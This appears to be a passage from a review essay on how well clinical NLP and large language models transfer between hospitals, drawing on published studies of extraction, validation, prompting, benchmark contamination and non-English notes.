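If all this is right, external validation is insufficient, and a pass at one hospital should not be treated as permission to use the model at another. Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that external validation may not even be necessary, but the premises don't establish this. A hospital's first test of a model it played no part in building is, strictly, an external validation. The later studies of Epic's sepsis model were also external validations, and they revealed its weakness.

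### Replies to the argument

Many hospitals can't carry out the proposal. Suppose a hospital wants to check a system's recall for a condition mentioned in 2% of its notes. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 6 points, it needs about 100 notes that mention the condition, so staff would have to read about 5,000. At three minutes a note, that is 250 hours of work by someone with medical training, and the hospital would have to repeat it at every check. Silent mode avoids this work only if the correct answer becomes known later without anyone reading notes, which happens with readmission but not with extraction or question answering.

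The hospitals that most need to check and adjust a model may have the least data for doing so. In the ClinicLLM study, the model trained on all four hospitals did worst at Hospital 4, the smallest. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving out whole regions with little data could perpetuate global health inequity. Requiring every site to validate models for itself would protect patients in such places from an untested model, but it could also leave them without any model.

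Fine-tuning on local data can also perpetuate local mistakes. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a system on a registry that omits 30% of wound infections, all of the same mild kind. The system could learn to omit them too. If it did, and found every other infection, its recall would be 100% against the registry but 70% in reality. Retesting it every quarter against the same registry would not reveal the error. Annotators from outside the hospital would be more likely to notice the omissions.

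The Iowa team's work on the hip-replacement program carries a milder version of this risk. To identify the materials of the artificial joint, they changed the program's default answer to match the mix of cases at Iowa. This is sensible while Iowa's surgeons keep using the same implants. If they switch, the default could be wrong for every report that doesn't state the materials. Regular checks would eventually catch the errors, but only after they had entered the data.

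A local test can't expose a shortcut that works locally. In the invented example of the heart failure specialists who write in fragments, the rule based on writing style scored 90% at hospital A, while the rule based on medical evidence scored 85%. The style rule would keep scoring higher in each year's validation at A until the specialists retired or the hospital introduced a template. A single test at hospital B, where the style rule is no better than guessing, would reveal the problem before anyone relied on the rule.

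An outside test is useful even if hospital A never intends to share its model, because it can show A that the model depends on local writing habits. A defender of local validation could answer that A has no reason to care about hospital B, and that 90% is better than 85%. This is reasonable if those habits are stable and someone checks often enough to notice when they change, but without the outside test A wouldn't know to watch them.

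Marconi and Cabitza (2025) review the growing concern that medical machine learning results don't hold up in other settings. Because of this concern, they continue to recommend external validation and robustness tests. Cabitza had earlier proposed measuring how much an external dataset differs from the training data, so that readers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. Youssef and colleagues call this a step in the right direction but object that it still uses a few datasets to predict performance on others.

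## Whether large language models close the gap

Fine-tuning, rule editing and repeated local checks all require a hospital's time and labelled notes. Large language models seem to offer a way to avoid most of this work. The argument is that systems do worse at a new hospital because their training data lacked the wording and layouts used there. A large language model has learned from so much text that little of this should be unfamiliar. If a hospital only prompts the model, nobody has fine-tuned it on another hospital's labelled notes, so it can't have learned shortcuts that work only at that other hospital. Its scores should therefore be similar everywhere, however people word their questions.

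The argument that large language models close the gap applies fully only to prompted models. When developers fine-tune a large model on one hospital's notes, it has a source hospital just as BERT does, and its only advantage over BERT is broader pretraining. A prompted model has no source hospital in this sense, but the person who wrote its prompt was usually looking at a particular hospital's notes.

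### Does pretraining make hospital notes familiar?

Pretraining exposes a general model to most medical vocabulary, because articles and textbooks are plentiful online. Hospital notes are much rarer there because they are private. In the tests reported in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), small models pretrained on clinical text matched or beat much larger general ones, but general models have improved greatly since then. The paper also warns against publicly releasing models trained on notes such as MIMIC's without checking how much patient information they leak.

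*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (November 2025) describes NYU's Lang1 models, which were pretrained on 80 billion tokens of NYU clinical text and 627 billion from the internet. The researchers used 668,331 notes to build five tasks: predicting readmission, death, length of stay and insurance denials, and coding patients' other illnesses. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on every task except predicting death, with AUCs between 0.37 and 0.72 on the other four. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion parameters had AUCs 3.6% to 6.8% higher than fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. In a talk in August 2025, Lavender Jiang, the study's first author, conjectured that the internet lacks the specialised knowledge these tasks need.

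This is good evidence that broad pretraining is not enough for prediction, but four of the five tasks require predicting something the note doesn't state. Whether an insurer will refuse a claim, for example, depends on the insurer, so a model could interpret the whole note correctly and still be unable to predict the outcome. Extracting information that the note does state is a fairer test of whether pretraining has made a model familiar with hospital notes.

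### Fine-tuned models on unseen notes

Hu and colleagues annotated 1,588 notes from four sources: 1,342 from UT Physicians, a medical practice in Texas, 146 from MTSamples, a public collection of sample reports, and 50 each from MIMIC-III and the 2010 i2b2 challenge. They used one set of guidelines throughout, which limits answer shift. They fine-tuned BERT and several LLaMA models released in 2023 and 2024, and kept the i2b2 notes for testing. The models had to find problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, and then the details attached to each, such as a dose or a negation. These are the exact-match F1 scores:

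| | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notes | 1,292 | 96 | 25 | 0 |
| Entities, LLaMA-3-70B | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Entities, BERT | 0.921 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Details, LLaMA-3-70B | 0.937 | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Details, BERT | 0.898 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.703 |

From UT Physicians to i2b2, BERT lost 12 points on entities, while the larger model, LLaMA, lost 6. On details, each lost about 19 points. LLaMA was still the better model, but its broader pretraining did not reduce this drop. Similar losses in two different models suggest that the details in the i2b2 notes were harder to find or less consistently labelled. A model trained on i2b2 notes under the same guidelines would show how much of the loss this explains, but Hu and colleagues didn't train one.

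About half of LLaMA's lead on i2b2 entities came from marking boundaries more accurately, since the lead shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.6 under relaxed matching. LLaMA took 36 seconds per i2b2 note on two processors, while BERT took less than two seconds on one. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for hospitals that already have plenty of labelled notes.

The 25 MIMIC-III training notes may have had more influence than their small number suggests, possibly because MIMIC-III notes are long and contain many labelled items. BERT scored 0.783 on i2b2 when trained on those 25 alone, only 1.5 points less than when trained on all 1,413 notes. Some of the i2b2 notes come from the same hospital as the MIMIC-III notes, Beth Israel, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the same model did slightly better (0.804) on MTSamples, which has no known connection with that hospital. Separate scores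 for the i2b2 notes from each hospital would help to show whether the shared hospital matters.

LLaMA's advantage over BERT also depended on which unseen notes the models were tested on. When Hu and colleagues trained both models only on MIMIC-III, LLaMA led BERT by one point on i2b2 (0.793 to 0.783) and by ten on UT Physicians (0.761 to 0.661). The BERT model for entities had been pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, which may be why it nearly matched LLaMA on the i2b2 notes, also from Boston, but not on the UT Physicians notes from Texas. The results table lists this LLaMA as LLaMA-3 70B in its caption but as LLaMA-2 7B in its rows, so the model's size is uncertain.

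Newer open models still benefit greatly from training on the task. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Qwen3.5 9B and the older Llama 3.1 8B under federated learning, in which each hospital trains its own copy of a model and a server merges the changes, so that no notes leave the hospital. UT Physicians, MTSamples and MIMIC-III served as the three hospitals. With only 30 training steps at each, models that had first trained on public biomedical annotations scored 15 points (Qwen) and 19 points (Llama) higher on entity F1 than those that had not. After 480 steps the advantage was about one point.

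At 30 steps, the advantage on i2b2 was also about 15 points for both models. But this external test is less independent than the one by Hu and colleagues, because MIMIC-III was now one of the three training sites.

### Social factors in notes

Clinicians describe a patient's job, housing or family support in many different ways, so if broad pretraining helps anywhere, it should help with these social factors.

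Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, fine-tuned Flan-T5 models to recognise sentences about employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support. The training sentences came from the notes of radiotherapy patients. Some models also trained on synthetic sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. They report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. These are the scores of the largest model, Flan-T5 XXL:

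| Training sentences | Radiotherapy | Immunotherapy, same hospital system | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The best home score, 0.70, and the best MIMIC-III score, 0.57, belong to different models, so comparing them would be misleading. The model trained only on real sentences lost 8 points on MIMIC-III, and the one with synthetic sentences lost 15. The synthetic sentences improved the score only at the home hospital.

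The loss also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For the model trained on real sentences, F1 for relationships was 0.93 on the immunotherapy notes and 0.91 on MIMIC-III, while F1 for housing fell from 0.55 to zero. Housing is one of seven classes, counting sentences with no social factor, but it accounts for about 60% of the difference in macro-F1 between the two sets. The training data had only 20 examples of housing problems, so the model may never have learned the class well enough for it to transfer.

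Guevara and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with GPT-4 only on synthetic sentences, where the fine-tuned models did better on one of two tasks. That comparison doesn't test how well either kind of model performs on notes from a new hospital.

Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, annotated 21 social factors in notes from four institutions. A fine-tuned LLaMA model did best, with F1 above 0.9 for detecting the factors and above 0.84 when it also had to give their values, such as current or past smoking. These scores come from training and testing on the same dataset. Keloth and colleagues report that applying models to a different dataset was still difficult, even though they had annotated all four under one scheme. Their F1 is micro-averaged, which gives common factors more weight, so the 0.9 is not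 directly comparable with the 0.70 of Guevara and colleagues.

Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Evaluating Fairness and Generalizability of Large Language Models for Social Isolation Extraction*, Chinthala, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large on passages from three health systems. Its macro-F1 was 0.94 on passages annotators had already selected, but on 900 complete notes it ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across sites. Recall for social isolation stayed at 0.94 or above, so false positives probably caused most of the drop. Complete notes contain many sentences that mention family or living arrangements but have no bearing on isolation, and the model has to reject them all. Performance varied far more by type of note than by patients' age, sex or race.

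### Prompted models on notes from Pakistan

The best evidence for the argument comes from a hospital network in Pakistan. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, had six clinicians label 200 notes from the Shaukat Khanum cancer hospitals. They compared four fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, which they only prompted. These are the F1 scores for finding problems, tests and treatments:

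| | i2b2 notes | Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, trained on i2b2 | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| BioMegatron, trained on i2b2 | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 |
| ClinicalBERT, trained on i2b2 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| BioBERT, trained on i2b2 | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.767 | 0.910 | – |

The fine-tuned models lost 19 points on average when tested on notes from Pakistan. Models trained there scored about 15 points higher on the same notes, so roughly three-quarters of the loss came from training elsewhere. That portion includes the effect of unfamiliar annotation habits as well as unfamiliar notes, because local training exposed the models to both.

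GPT-3.5 did better on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones, as one would hope of a model not trained on a particular hospital's notes. However, its score of 0.910 is probably not comparable with the other models' scores. Its reported accuracy equals its recall on both sets of notes, whereas the other models' accuracy is well above their recall. Accuracy and recall are equal when recall is averaged over all labels in proportion to their frequency, so the researchers apparently scored GPT-3.5 by a different method. If that average included the label for words outside any entity, notes with more such words could raise the score even if the model were no better at identifying entities.

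The question answering results are easier to compare because every model is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Models trained on emrQA scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on emrQA and between 0.29 and 0.60 on the Pakistani notes, which were new to them. GPT-3.5 scored lower on emrQA, at 0.63, but beat all of these models on the Pakistani notes, at 0.74. Models trained on the Pakistani notes did better still on those notes, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90.

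Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's low benchmark scores partly to strict word matching. This is plausible for emrQA, because its reference answers are whole lines, which a sensible answer will often match poorly. The rise in GPT-3.5's scores in Pakistan may therefore be due more to emrQA's reference answers than to the model's ability to handle new notes.

### Forty-six models at two institutions

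*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 10 November 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested how well 46 models identified which of 29 conditions patients had. It used 180 admission notes from the US National Institutes of Health and 200 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1 (72.5), followed by Qwen 2 72B (72.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72.2). GPT-4o scored 70.7.

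The newest of these models date from around the end of 2024, and today's would probably score higher. No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on labelled notes from several hospitals.

The study provides little evidence about transfer, because the main results combine the two institutions. In a separate analysis, the institution didn't significantly affect the precision of the open models. That is mildly encouraging, but other differences between the institutions could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one. Their notes were of different types, a medical student labelled those from the NIH and a radiology resident labelled the others, and no note had two annotators. Blood loss anaemia was present in 0.6% of the NIH patients and 26.5% of the others.

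The best models from four families all scored between 70 and 73, but they did much better on clearly defined conditions. GPT and Claude models had F1 scores of about 93 for hypertension and 100 for HIV, though only 12 patients had HIV. One possible reason for the difference is that the prompt named each condition without defining it, so the models could apply different criteria from the annotators. The annotators found "other neurologic disorders" in 59% of the MIMIC patients, which suggests a broad definition. If so, more careful reading wouldn't necessarily raise a model's score.

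*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of this problem. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, had an F1 of 0.602 on the MTSamples entities when it had to match their exact boundaries and 0.834 when any overlap was enough. This gap was 23 points, compared with 6 points for the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-70B of Hu and colleagues on the same collection. GPT-4o evidently found most of the entities but had no way to learn where these annotators began and ended a phrase.

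Small models had more basic difficulties. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.345 on MIMIC-III without training and 0.850 after federated training.

Newer commercial models have reduced the need for training on some tasks. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (May 2026), Wang, Kabir and colleagues found that recent GPT models without fine-tuning, including GPT-5-mini, outperformed a rule-based system at finding social factors.

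### The prompt has a source hospital

Developers usually run a prompt on some notes, read the errors and add instructions until the output improves. This is a form of training, although it changes the prompt rather than the model's weights.

Suppose a hospital's tables list the patient's value first and a reference value second, as Weill Cornell's heart reports did. A developer might add the instruction "Ignore the second number in each row." This would correct errors at that hospital but cause them at one that prints the reference value first. In this respect, the instruction is like a rule in a rule-based system.

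*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tests prompts for finding protected health information (PHI), the details that de-identification removes, at only one institution. The researchers wrote two sets of extra instructions after studying a basic prompt's errors on 100 notes, then measured the improvement on the same 100 notes. They acknowledge that these gains are in-sample and that nobody knows whether the instructions would help elsewhere. A second set of 49 notes came from the same institution, so results on those notes couldn't show this either.

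Choosing the best of many prompts inflates the chosen prompt's score if it is measured on the same notes used to choose it, just as it does when choosing among models. Readers cannot estimate this effect when a paper reports only the final prompt. As with any other training, researchers can avoid the problem by finalising the prompt first, then testing it on notes that nobody consulted while writing it.

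Small changes to a prompt can affect a large language model's results even when the meaning stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) tested two prompts that differed only in the structure of the answer template. GPT-OSS gave stable results, while Mistral's varied a great deal. Models have shown a similar sensitivity to wording on altered exam questions, so broad pretraining does not always make wording unimportant.

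Two studies suggest that the choice of model can affect results less than how carefully the task is defined, but more than how the prompt is worded. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared 15 models on six extraction tasks from several centres, in more than one language. No model was significantly better across all the tasks, and defining the task carefully often helped more than trying more large models. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), switching between two models changed the main admission category for close to half of the discharge summaries, more than rewording the prompt did. These results are compatible because rewording an instruction leaves the task's definition unchanged, while defining a variable properly specifies what the model should look for.

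The second result also matters for hospitals that use commercial models. Vendors regularly withdraw old versions, so a hospital may have to switch to a new one. The model's outputs could then change even if the hospital's notes, patients and prompt stay the same, and any earlier validation would apply only to the old version.

### Benchmark text in the pretraining data

Large language models may also score well on public notes partly because their pretraining data included those notes or their labels, an advantage they would not have on a hospital's private notes.

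MTSamples is on the open web, and Hu and colleagues posted their annotated version in a public code repository. They could not share the notes from MIMIC-III and i2b2, but they posted the text and position of each labelled entity. Any model later trained on public code might have had these labels in its training data, including Qwen3.5, which Cao and colleagues tested on the same four sources. Cao and colleagues found a similar improvement on i2b2 with the older Llama 3.1, so exposure to the labels probably doesn't explain that result.

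Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models may have trained on MIMIC-IV notes. Comparing scores on public and private notes is not enough to detect this, because one set may simply be harder. A control model that cannot have encountered the public notes would help. If *M* is the suspect model's score and *C* the control's, the advantage from exposure is roughly

(*M*(public) − *M*(private)) − (*C*(public) − *C*(private)).

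For example, if the suspect model scores 90 on public notes and 80 on private ones, and the control scores 75 and 73, exposure may account for about 8 points. The estimate depends on the public notes being easier by the same amount for both models, which would be doubtful if the models differed greatly in ability.

In the Pakistani study, GPT-3.5 scored lower on i2b2 and emrQA, which may have been in its training data, than on private notes from Lahore and elsewhere, so exposure to the benchmarks doesn't seem to have helped it much. A model trained on a benchmark can still fail to reproduce its labelling rules.

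### Other languages

Much pretraining text is in English, so a hospital that writes in another language is a harder test. Results depend heavily on the language and the model.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (March 2026) tested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the complete records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model made 63 confirmed errors in 1,664 answers, so it was about 96% correct, assuming the answers that the automatic grader accepted were right. Finnish is therefore not much of an obstacle to a good open model, at least for questions about one disease.

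*Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* describes a smaller model, Flan-T5 Large, fine-tuned on notes from Nantes University Hospital. The model had F1 scores above 0.80 for well-documented factors such as tobacco use and marital status, but did worse on income, education and housing. The paper links some errors to the model's tokenizer, which splits words into pieces and was designed mainly for English. Other errors came from inconsistent annotation, which a better model could not have fixed.

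In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 medical questions in English and matching ones in Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but far less text online. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful. Five models small enough to run on local hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a frontier model from Google fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

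There were only 12 questions in each language, and they were about general medicine rather than notes, but the difference between the small models and the frontier model is too large to ignore. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which gave them no advantage in Hausa. Hospitals that must keep their notes on site often choose small models for privacy. They could learn little about the model they would use from a frontier model's good result in English.

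### What better reading cannot supply

A future model that understood any note as well as an experienced doctor does could still perform differently at different hospitals, because some of the information it needs isn't in the text.

Some terms in clinical notes have a meaning specific to one hospital. A note might say that staff moved a patient to "4 West", and neither a visiting doctor nor a model could tell whether that was an intensive care ward without a list of the wards. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested models on reports of stroke procedures from a single health system and warns that local templates and terms could affect results elsewhere. Names cause similar trouble. The model that Posada and colleagues trained at Stanford missed most hospital names in Boston notes.

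Annotation conventions can also be impossible to infer. In the ArchEHR-QA competition, systems lost many points because they couldn't tell which sentences the annotators considered essential and which supplementary. A prompt can include a convention that someone has written down, but training can also teach unwritten ones. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70-billion-parameter models could recognise notes with too little evidence for a firm diagnosis under set criteria. Without fine-tuning, the best model had an F1 of about 0.10 on MIMIC-IV notes. After fine-tuning on 17,057 MIMIC-IV notes, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.71 on that dataset and averaged 0.57 on notes from the University of Minnesota. Most of the improvement carried over to Minnesota, where the same diagnostic criteria applied.

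A large language model cannot extract facts from documents it is not given. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* compared a model's reading of about 6,500 discharge summaries with the hospital's billing codes for acute kidney injury. In 150 cases only the codes recorded the injury, and in 103 only the model reported it. Some of these disagreements will be misreadings or coding errors. In others, the summary probably omitted the injury, and the model would have needed the laboratory results or daily notes to find it.
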